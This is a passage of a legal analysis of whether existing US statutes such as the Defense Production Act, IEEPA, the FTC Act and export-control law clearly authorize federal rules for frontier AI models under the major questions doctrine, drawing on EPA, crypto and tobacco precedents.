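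Licensing would also change an agency's role more than any of the other rules would. BIS would decide which models Americans could build and use, much as EPA would have decided how much of the country's electricity came from coal. The FTC's role would change less under the safety-practice rule, but the agency would still go from punishing unfair conduct to writing technical standards.

Lack of expertise would be a problem mainly for the FTC, which knows a great deal about data security but much less about whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. The agency could borrow standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but Mark and Scher point out that Congress gave NIST no power to enforce standards or punish companies that ignore them. A challenger would argue that the FTC was adding enforcement power that Congress had chosen to withhold.

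Failed bills would count mostly against licensing, for the reasons given in the discussion of the tobacco case. State law matters only if a federal rule displaces it. According to PYMNTS, state attorneys general have already used the doctrine to oppose displacement, telling the Federal Communications Commission that it would need unmistakably clear authorization from Congress to override broad categories of state AI law. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* similarly suggests that a court may doubt that a 1914 statute lets the FTC displace a state rule about a recently developed AI tool. Any of the sample rules would be safer if it said plainly that state laws remain in force.

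### New technology under old words

The most general defense of an AI rule is that statutes often apply to things that did not exist when Congress passed them. On this view, applying an old statute to a new technology is ordinary statutory interpretation and needs no special authorization from Congress.

The best precedent is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Clean Air Act told EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new cars that it judged to contribute to pollution that might endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases. It relied on the tobacco case, arguing that climate change was so important that Congress would have addressed it directly. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that the definition of "air pollutant" covered any substance emitted into the air, and that carbon dioxide plainly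 fit.

Stevens accepted that the Congress that wrote the law might not have known that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. He thought this did not matter, because Congress knew that science and circumstances would change and chose broad words to keep the act from becoming obsolete. He quoted an earlier decision holding that when a statute covers a situation Congress did not expect, this "demonstrates breadth" and not ambiguity. In his view, the tobacco case was different because the FDA had repeatedly said it lacked power over tobacco while Congress passed its own tobacco laws, whereas EPA had said in 1998 that it could regulate greenhouse gases.

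Massachusetts v. EPA would help an agency defend an AI rule. Climate change was as important and as disputed in 2007 as AI is now, yet the Court treated it as falling within the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. The decision also left EPA with a familiar tool, since the agency had been setting emission standards for cars for decades.

Later decisions narrowed this argument. In *Utility Air*, the Court said that the broad definition did not automatically apply throughout the act, and that judges must ask whether it makes sense in the particular program. The Court rejected permits for small sources on that ground, but it allowed EPA to require large plants that already needed permits for other pollutants to use the best available controls for greenhouse gases too. These plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sources, compared with 3% for the additional sources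 that EPA had wanted to include. EPA could therefore add a new pollutant to an existing duty, but it could not use that pollutant to extend the permit requirement to millions of new sources.

The other limit comes from *West Virginia*. Nobody in that case disputed that carbon dioxide was a pollutant or that EPA could regulate power plants. EPA lost because it claimed a new kind of power over them. Justice Kagan repeated the argument from *Massachusetts* that Congress writes broadly to keep a statute from becoming obsolete, but only in dissent. The decision left *Massachusetts* in place, but the current Court would probably not extend it. Chief Justice Roberts dissented in that 2007 case, along with Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito.

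These cases allow an agency to apply an established power to something new, but give it much less room to claim a new kind of power. The reporting rule would use an established power, because BIS would be sending a survey to a new industry. The licensing rule would apply a new kind of power to something new, and calling a frontier model a new kind of product does not explain where the power to forbid it comes from. The analogy with greenhouse gases is also imperfect for every AI rule. The phrase "any air pollutant" describes what EPA regulates and easily covers carbon dioxide, but none of the older statutes contains a phrase that covers frontier models so directly.

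### What happened in the crypto-asset cases

Lawsuits over crypto-assets, which are tradable digital tokens, are the closest test of these arguments for a new digital technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that many of these tokens were securities under statutes from 1933 and 1934. The statutes cover stocks and bonds by name, as well as any "investment contract". In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court defined an investment contract as an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits to come from the efforts of others.

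The SEC sued Terraform Labs, which had sold several crypto tokens. The company argued that Congress had never clearly authorized the agency to regulate crypto-assets. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected this defense in July 2023. He wrote that an industry has vast economic and political significance only if it resembles the industries the Supreme Court has already put in that category. He considered crypto important but wrote that it would "ignore reality" to place it on the same plane as energy or tobacco. He reasoned that if crypto qualified, almost every large industry would too, and agencies could not do the work Congress created them to do.

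Rakoff also reasoned that the SEC wanted crypto sellers to give investors truthful information, as it requires of everyone who sells securities, and was not trying to run the crypto market. Congress had chosen a general phrase like "investment contract" because it expected people to keep inventing new schemes, so the SEC did not need a statute that mentioned tokens.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the same court agreed in March 2024, in the SEC's case against Coinbase, a large crypto trading platform. The agency claimed that Coinbase was acting as a stock exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering. Failla repeated Rakoff's view of the industry's size and added that the securities markets, which Congress had expressly put under the SEC's authority, were larger than the crypto market. She thought it perhaps more important that the SEC was claiming no new power. If the agency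 won, some token sales would have to comply with long-standing law. She did not think pending bills on crypto changed this.

Coinbase had evidence that resembled the FDA's old disclaimers. In May 2021, the SEC's chairman had suggested to Congress that only Congress could fill a gap in the agency's power over crypto exchanges. Failla considered this under Coinbase's separate argument that it had not received fair notice, and rejected that argument because of the SEC's overall record. The agency had warned in 2017 that some tokens could be securities and had published guidelines in 2019. An AI agency could protect itself in the same way by stating early and repeatedly how it thinks an old statute applies.

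Both judges sat on trial courts, so no other court has to follow their rulings. Failla later allowed an appeal, according to filings collected by Law360, but the SEC dropped the case in February 2025, before the appeals court could rule. Rakoff's treatment of the industry's size is also open to question. Mondaq's *A Disagreement Among Judges in the Same Courthouse Arises*, a lawyers' note on the decision, cites a figure of $3 trillion in discussing that point. The government projected that the Clean Power Plan would reduce GDP by at least $1 trillion, but a judge should not compare the two figures directly, because the first is the total value of all tokens rather than their contribution to the economy.

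Judges also had doubts about how the SEC used its power. Coinbase had asked the agency to write rules for crypto, and the SEC refused with little explanation. In January 2025, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the SEC to explain its refusal better but did not order it to write rules, according to Kramer Levin's *Third Circuit Chides SEC for Terse Refusal to Engage in Crypto Rulemaking*. Judge Bibas wrote separately that the SEC had deprived crypto companies of fair notice by acting only through enforcement. But the court found it "unremarkable" that new financial instruments do not always fit neatly within the existing rules, as quoted in Steptoe's *Crypto Wine and Ill Fitting Regulatory Bottles*. Lawyers for an agency regulating AI would quote that line, although it does not concern the major questions doctrine.

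### Does it matter that these were lawsuits?

The SEC was enforcing a statute against particular companies rather than issuing a rule for an industry, which may have helped it. Failla cited a 2023 Idaho decision in the FTC's suit against Kochava, a data broker. That judge found that the doctrine did not apply because the FTC was merely asking a court to interpret and apply a statute. If that reasoning is right, the FTC could sue a frontier developer over an unsafe release more easily than it could issue the safety-practice rule.

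Scholars disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies only to actions that resemble legislation, such as rules, or also to enforcement. *Finding the Major Questions Doctrine* (Squitieri) notes that some scholars would limit it to the former, as Phillips and Baumann did in a 2024 article. Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, argues that it applies to enforcement as well. He points out that agencies often change the law by bringing a case under a new reading of a statute. The target may then be liable for something it did before the agency announced that reading, and other companies have no chance to comment. If the doctrine covered only rules, an agency could avoid it by using enforcement, the less open procedure.

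Precedents also support Capozzi, the Solicitor General of Missouri, whose office often challenges federal agencies. The 1897 railroad case that Gorsuch cites began when the Interstate Commerce Commission went to court to enforce an order, and the assisted suicide case concerned a statement of how the Attorney General would enforce the drug laws. It would be strange if an agency could gain through a lawsuit a power it could not claim in a rule. But an agency usually claims less power in a single lawsuit than in a rule. The FTC could sue one developer over one careless release without committing itself to a testing code for all developers, and a judge could decide the case without considering such a code.

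### Why AI may be treated differently from crypto

Much of Rakoff's reasoning about size would not help an AI agency. He asked whether crypto was on the same plane as energy and tobacco, and a judge in 2026 would have trouble saying that AI is not, since the planned spending of four companies alone exceeds 2% of US GDP. To justify a rule, supporters of regulation will also say that AI could transform the economy or cause a catastrophe, and the challenger will quote them to argue that the rule raises a major question. Crypto regulators didn't face this problem because they never had to claim that crypto might endanger the whole country.

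The second part of the crypto rulings still helps agencies because it does not depend on size. Both judges thought the SEC was doing its usual job in a new market, and BIS can say the same about the reporting rule. The argument is much weaker for licensing. The SEC was asking Coinbase to follow the rules for existing exchanges, but there is no existing license for general-purpose AI.

The statutes differ too. The SEC relied on a statutory phrase that Congress designed to cover unforeseen products and on a test that courts had applied for nearly eighty years. The FTC has the closest equivalent. Congress banned "unfair" practices without listing them, and the agency has applied the word to new industries for decades. Applying the ban to a developer that released a model after ignoring obvious dangers would be a fairly natural extension. The crypto cases give the FTC less support for the more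 ambitious step of requiring every developer to run a long list of tests.

### What legal writers expect

Researchers began warning about the doctrine before any agency had proposed a frontier AI rule. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) cautioned that the Court might strike down any effort by Congress or the White House to regulate AI. That overstates the danger, because the doctrine governs how courts read the authority Congress gives agencies and would not stop Congress from writing AI rules into a statute itself. To avoid the problem, Brookings suggested that the government buy AI services only from companies that follow voluntary standards.

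Mark and Scher are the most definite, writing that there is "no doubt" that a requirement for government approval of AI models would implicate the doctrine. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Their first reason is the importance of AI, including private investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. By itself, this reason is too broad, because it would apply equally to a reporting rule. Their second, better reason is that no agency has specific authority to regulate the capabilities of AI models, and an agency that required approval would be claiming that authority. Both work at organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and think approval rules are good policy, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

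The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, takes a similar view of licensing. Its *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* advises that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation, but that older statutes might achieve some of the same goals. The institute is more cautious about narrower rules. One of its posts says only that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be a major question in certain regulatory contexts. That seems right, since the same definition might trigger a filing requirement in one rule and a ban in another.

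Other writers are more concerned about the doctrine's demands on Congress. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the doctrine in effect requires Congress to speak clearly on technical and contested questions that it had handed to agencies and may struggle to deal with itself. This is difficult for AI because Congress would have to describe in advance a technology that may look quite different by the time an agency applies the law.

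The Institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* shows how the major questions doctrine could threaten a rule even under a new statute. Suppose Congress creates a licensing system for frontier models and tells BIS to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that make a model subject to it. BIS starts with a compute threshold. Ten years later, someone finds a way to train extremely capable models with little compute, so BIS adds a test based on capabilities. Developers of the new models sue. A court inclined against regulation might hold that a general power to update the definition did not clearly authorize BIS to extend licensing to a large new part of the industry using a less objective test.

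BIS ought to win that case, because Congress would have chosen licensing itself and told the agency to keep the definition current. The government has also made such updates before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls worked poorly for several years. That history is a reason for Congress to authorize BIS to change the kind of measure as well as the number.

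## Whether existing statutes clearly authorize AI rules

If a court decides that an AI rule raises a major question, the agency must show that its enabling statute clearly authorizes the rule. None of the older statutes mentions AI models, so the argument would be about what Congress allowed the agency to do, and to whom. The government lost the student debt case over the words "waive or modify", which suggests that a statute's verbs will matter most. By that measure, existing statutes support the reporting rule and the cloud identification rule fairly well, the safety-practice rule somewhat, and the licensing rule hardly at all.

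### The survey power in section 705

The reporting rule would rest on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which BIS quoted in the Federal Register when it proposed its own version of the rule in 2024. The section lets the President "require such reports" from "any person" as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. He can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The power covers studies of how well US industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS.

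A company that willfully refuses to answer commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. BIS must keep the answers confidential unless the President finds that confidentiality would harm the national defense. The government must also define the purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

Most of these surveys attract little attention. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

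Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to use the same power on AI. The order covered developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also covered anyone with a large enough computing cluster, whether or not they were training a model. BIS proposed to set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, in about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% it would take about a month. BIS would therefore have learned who could soon train a frontier model, as well as who was already training one.

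Three of BIS's four reasons for wanting the information fit the statute better than the fourth. BIS wanted to know whether defense manufacturers would have access to the models they needed, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them. A study of the defense industry's capacity would naturally cover these questions. The fourth reason was to prepare for adversaries and terrorists using the models, and BIS planned to ask for the results of model tests involving biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Those results concern the danger a model poses to the public more than its contribution to defense production.

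The government could still defend these questions. The DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security, which the act says includes efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism. But the information must also help someone administer the DPA, whose main tools are contracts and subsidies. BIS argued that the test results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter dangerous capabilities. That connection is weaker, and a court looking for clear authorization might strike down these questions, the part of the rule that matters most for safety, and uphold the rest.

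### Objections to the reporting rule

Critics objected to using the DPA at all. At a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", they argued that Congress wrote the act to get goods produced for national defense, not to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, makes the broader complaint that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general economic tool by expanding the definition of national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the critics some support when it announced its proposal, writing that the reports would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds more like safety regulation than an industrial survey.

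The critics are right about what Congress had in mind in 1950, but section 705 does not require a war or an emergency, and Congress has since added homeland security to the definition of national defense. The wording is also a better fit than in the student debt case, where the government had to stretch "modify" to cover a new program. "Require such reports" is an ordinary description of what the reporting rule does. A judge who followed Justice Barrett's approach would add that BIS has sent mandatory surveys to industry for decades, but one who followed Justice Gorsuch's might want some sign that Congress had considered permanent reporting on a product's safety, and there is none.

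Section 705 lets the government obtain information, but that power does not clearly include making a company create it. BIS asked for the results of safety tests that developers had already conducted, so a developer that had run no tests could comply by saying so. A rule ordering developers to run particular tests and report the results would have much weaker statutory support. For the same reason, the section does not support the safety-practice rule or the licensing rule, since a power to require reports or conduct inspections does not include a power to approve.

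No court ruled on these arguments before President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The revocation left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place, so a later administration could propose the rule again.

### A statute that keeps expiring

The government can use section 705 only while Congress keeps renewing the DPA. The act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The latest extension, one sentence in a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in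 early September.

The act is therefore due to expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, and section 705 is not among them. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse but can continue with existing ones. A reporting rule does not rest on a contract, so a developer whose quarterly report fell due during a lapse would have a good argument for not filing it.

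Each side can also use the renewals to argue about what Congress intended. BIS sent its mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024, and Congress has since extended the act three times without removing the survey power. The government could compare this to the tobacco case, where Congress passed new laws knowing the agency's position. The comparison is weak because the tobacco statutes dealt with smoking, while a changed date in a spending bill is poor evidence that anyone in Congress was thinking about AI.

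The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 2031. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. Its drafters could settle whether the act authorizes AI reporting requirements by adding one sentence to section 705.

### Title I and the threat to Anthropic

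Title I of the DPA is far more coercive than section 705. Its priorities power lets the President require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of other work. Its allocation power lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers.

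In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which sold its models to the military but would not allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to back down. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare, and instead designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

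Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that what the Act authorizes depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. If the Pentagon had only wanted its existing order filled before those of other customers, Title I would plainly have allowed it. If it wanted the same model without the usage restrictions, Anthropic could have cited a Commerce Department regulation on priority contracts that lets a supplier reject an order when the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The Pentagon would have answered that a usage policy is not such a term, and a court could reasonably go either way. If the Pentagon had demanded a model retrained to remove the safeguards, Anthropic could have replied that it did not supply such a product, which is another ground for rejection under the regulations.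 The statute itself only covers contracts that a company is "capable" of performing, and it is unclear whether a company is capable of delivering a model that it could build but never has.

The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that forcing a developer to remove its safety measures would itself be an extraordinary act of technology regulation. The major questions doctrine would apply to that demand too. If a court doubts that a 1950 statute lets an agency require safeguards on AI models, it should also doubt that the statute lets the Pentagon order their removal.

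The best argument that Title I could support the safety-practice rule or the licensing rule starts with the allocation power, which the President may use "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. Computing clusters are facilities, so he might allocate them only to developers that follow certain practices or have a permit. This is a possible reading of the words, but the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading of "modify" in the student debt case. To allocate something is to divide a limited supply among its users, and a rule that nobody may train a model without approval does not divide anything. Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and critical to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Advanced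 chips may well be scarce, but a licensing rule is meant to prevent dangerous models, not to secure chips for the military.

The DPA's history also hurts the government's case. The 1950 version let the President requisition property and control prices, wages and credit, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953. Jones Walker describes the surviving allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War, so an agency using it for AI would have no recent practice to cite. The House renewal bill would narrow Title I further by limiting it to declared emergencies and disasters. Senators Warren and Kim objected to the threat against Anthropic, warning that using the DPA as a weapon against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). An agency that relied on Title I for an AI license would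 also risk losing that support, and the DPA needs Congress to renew it every few months.

### IEEPA and foreign cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) uses stronger verbs than the DPA but covers fewer people. Once the President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he may "investigate", "regulate" or "prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He may also require any person to keep full records of these transactions and report complete information about them.

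The cloud identification rule relies on that last power. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers for their attacks and disappearing before investigators could trace them. The Biden administration's 2023 order added a duty to report large AI training runs. Under the rule BIS proposed in January 2024, a provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks, the provider would generally have 15 days to report it. The Commerce Department could also order providers to restrict or close accounts belonging to particular foreigners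 or to customers in particular countries.

Most of this fits IEEPA's text well. A foreign company that rents computing power has an interest in the contract and in the data it stores. The 2026 tariff decision held that IEEPA does not let the President tax imports, but the statute expressly allows the government to demand records and reports on foreign transactions.

One of the rule's two weaker points is that it would impose identity checks on millions of Americans whose transactions IEEPA does not cover, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The government would reply that a power to require reports on foreign customers has to include the steps needed to find them. That argument is sensible, but a court that wanted clear authorization might ask for a lighter check, such as having customers declare their own nationality.

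The other obstacle is the declared emergency. Under IEEPA, the President may use the statute's powers only to deal with the declared threat. The cloud proposal relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity, which justifies asking about models that could break into computer networks but is a poor basis for asking about models that could help design a biological virus. The President could fix this by declaring a new emergency over foreign misuse of AI, so this is mainly a drafting problem.

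IEEPA would not support the licensing rule. An American company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to American customers is not dealing in foreign property, even if a foreign fund owns a few of its shares.

### The exemption for informational materials

In 1988 Congress also barred the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. In 1994 it strengthened the exemption, which now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

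The first attempt to ban TikTok failed because IEEPA exempts informational materials. In 2020 President Trump used the statute to prohibit business dealings with the Chinese-owned video app, and the Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop offering it. The government argued that it was regulating commercial services, not the videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban, reasoning that shutting down a video-sharing platform at least indirectly regulates the exchange of informational materials. Congress gave the government explicit authority in a 2024 statute that named TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld that statute in January 2025.

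Model weights might count as informational materials too. They are a file of numbers that people can copy onto a disk or send over the internet, and the phrase "regardless of format" is very broad. But computers can run weights, which makes them more like a tool than a photograph. The Treasury Department's sanctions regulations also exclude from the exemption materials that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. A foreign customer who rents chips to train a model is buying the means to create something new, so the cloud identification rule probably falls outside the exemption. The rule would be at more legal risk if the Commerce Department closed accounts to stop foreigners from downloading finished models. An IEEPA order against publishing open weights, which anyone can download, would be the hardest to defend.

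### "Unfair" practices under the FTC Act

The safety-practice rule needs a statute that covers domestic companies and lets an agency regulate their conduct. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act comes closest. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in nearly every industry. In 1994 Congress limited unfair practices to those that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

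The FTC has already used this test against companies that failed to take precautions. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The company argued that poor cybersecurity could not be an unfair practice. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2015, even though criminals had directly caused the harm. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition on shoppers without testing its accuracy, causing employees to wrongly treat customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. A settlement is weaker authority than a court's decision, but the complaint treated a failure to test an AI system as unfair.

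A frontier developer that ignored obvious dangers would have trouble distinguishing these cases. If its model produced working attacks on banks for anyone who asked, and the developer had never checked whether it would, the injured customers would be in a position much like that of Wyndham's customers.

The catastrophic risks that motivate most proposals for frontier AI rules fit the statute less easily, because of the word "likely". Suppose that skipping a test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, far more than the test would cost, but few people would call the attack likely. In the FTC's case against LabMD, a medical testing company, the Eleventh Circuit doubted in 2016 that the word could cover something with a low likelihood. The FTC can answer that Congress took the 1994 test largely from the agency's 1980 policy statement,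 which counted "a significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial injury. But Congress did not copy those words into the statute.

The FTC has also retreated from a legal theory that a safety-practice rule might need. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, of unfairly giving customers the means to write fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order and concluded that the complaint had not met the legal standard. A developer would cite that decision in any case about what users might do with its model.

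The FTC also needs different powers to write rules for all AI companies than to sue one of them. It could write the rules under section 18 of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1975. Section 18 allows rules that "define with specificity" unfair or deceptive practices, including requirements meant to prevent those practices. The text supports AI rules better than the FTC's critics sometimes admit, because a duty to test a model before release could be a requirement that prevents an unfair practice. The agency would have to show that the unfair practice is prevalent, hold a hearing where the parties can question witnesses, and support its findings with substantial evidence. Prevalence would be difficult to prove in an industry with perhaps 15 companies, most of which already test their models.

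Congress has cut back the FTC's power over unfairness when it thought the agency had gone too far. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising to young children, and in 1980 Congress barred it from basing such a rule on unfairness. In August 2024, a federal judge in Texas struck down an FTC rule that would have banned nearly all non-compete agreements, affecting about 30 million workers. That rule relied on a different and much vaguer provision, so the decision doesn't settle what section 18 allows. But it does show that a court may be unwilling to let an agency regulate an entire labor market on the basis of a few general words.

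The specificity requirement also limits how the FTC could write the rule. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's order against LabMD because it required the company to run a "reasonable" security program without specifying what that meant. A rule requiring developers to take "reasonable" precautions would have the same defect. The FTC would do better to define a narrow practice, such as releasing a model above a compute threshold without testing whether it gives meaningful help with cyberattacks. The full safety-practice rule, with its long list of security and testing standards, goes well beyond any practice the agency has shown to be unfair.

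### The contrast with export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is an example of clearer authorization. It directs the President to control the export of "items", defined as commodities, software and technology, and authorizes the Commerce Department to require licenses. It also sets up a continuing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and Congress said it expected the list of them to grow. Within about three months of the Act's passage, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for public comments on candidates for the list, including artificial intelligence.

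BIS used this statute for the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, with exceptions for 18 close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration called the rule burdensome and bad for relations with other countries, but did not say that BIS had lacked authority to issue it.

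If a challenge to the weights provision had reached a court, BIS could easily have defended the provision on the statute's text. A file of model weights is software or technology in the ordinary sense, sending it abroad is an export, and the statute mentions licenses. The chip quotas are more debatable. The statute directs the government to use export controls only as far as necessary for certain security and foreign policy goals, and a challenger could argue that dividing the world's chip supply among more than 100 countries is industrial planning. Even then, the dispute would be over how far BIS may use a power it certainly has.

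That authority covers only exports. Under the statute, these include giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, but not training a model in the United States and selling access to Americans. The authority may not even cover foreign access to American computers. BIS has long held that renting out computing power does not export the chips that provide it, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such access under export controls. The export-control statute would authorize the licensing rule if Congress replaced "export" with "train or release", but no older statute contains language close to that.

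### Using agencies to displace state AI laws

The same test applies to agency action that would reduce regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also directed the FTC to explain when the ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to change truthful outputs. Neither agency has a statute that mentions this power. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and a language model is not a communications network merely because people reach it over one. In 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC could not broadly override state net neutrality laws in an area where it had given up its own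 authority to regulate. The FTC's explanation would be a policy statement, which cannot bind a state by itself, and the FTC Act has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, the 1986 decision on agencies' need for a statute, the FCC lost its attempt to override state rules on how telephone companies account for depreciation. If a safety rule for frontier models needs clear authorization, an agency order overriding several states' safety laws needs it at least as much, because intruding on state law is one of the signs of a major question.

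### How well each statute supports each rule

The ratings below assume that a court has already found a major question, and they concern only the statutory text.

| Statute | Rule | Strength of textual support |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Reporting rule | Strong for training runs, security and reliability; moderate for tests of dangerous capabilities |
| DPA, section 705 | Safety-practice rule or licensing rule | None, because the section covers only information |
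| DPA, Title I | Safety-practice rule or licensing rule | Very weak, since "allocate" would have to mean "approve" |
| IEEPA | Cloud identification rule | Fairly strong for records and reports on foreign customers; weaker for checks on Americans |
| IEEPA | Licensing rule | None for domestic models; weak for open weights going abroad, because of the exemption for informational materials |
| FTC Act, sections 5 and 18 | Safety-practice rule | Moderate for a narrow duty to test for likely harms; weak for a full code |
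| FTC Act, sections 5 and 18 | Licensing rule | Very weak |
| Export Control Reform Act | License to export closed model weights | Strong |
| Export Control Reform Act | Licensing rule for domestic training and release | None |
| Communications Act or FTC Act | Agency preemption of state AI laws | Weak |

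## Whether a national-security purpose avoids the doctrine

If an agency's statutory text is weak, the government would probably argue that frontier models are a matter of national security and that the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authorization, does not apply to such matters. If a court agreed, the agency would need to show only that its reading of the statute is the better one. The Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in the 2026 tariff case but did not settle it.

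### The argument for an exception

Congress often gives the President broad powers over foreign affairs in a few general words, because nobody can predict which country will cause the next crisis or what will work against it. In 1794, for example, Congress let the President lay embargoes whenever he thought the public safety required them. If the doctrine is a way of working out what Congress probably meant, the argument goes, courts should not presume that Congress keeps large decisions in this area for itself.

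The Constitution also gives the President powers of his own, such as commanding the armed forces, negotiating treaties and nominating ambassadors. When he responds to a foreign threat, he may be using both a statute and his own authority, whereas a domestic agency has only the power Congress gives it. The doctrine requires clear authorization to protect Congress's lawmaking power, so there is less reason to apply it when the power does not belong to Congress alone.

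The remaining premise is that judges lack the executive's intelligence reports and its experience with other governments. Lawyers usually describe the executive's advantages as expertise, secrecy and speed.

These premises support different exceptions. An exception based on Congress's habit of delegating broadly should cover any statute on foreign affairs. One based on the President's own power should cover only subjects on which he has such power. One based on expertise would depend on whether the particular measure required it.

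In a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, because the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends there. He relied on both Congress's usual practice and the President's powers. He thought Congress means to give the President flexibility in those areas and specifies limits when it wants them. The case itself concerned the charge on phone bills that subsidizes communications services, mainly in rural and low-income areas, and did not involve security. The Court held that Congress had not given away its lawmaking power. Kavanaugh agreed, and added that the major questions doctrine eases worries about broad delegations "in the domestic sphere".

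No other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion, and the passage was unnecessary to deciding a case about phone subsidies. An AI agency would still quote it, because it lists national security separately from foreign policy. A requirement to test a model built in California and sold in Ohio is hardly a foreign-policy measure, but the government could call it a national-security measure.

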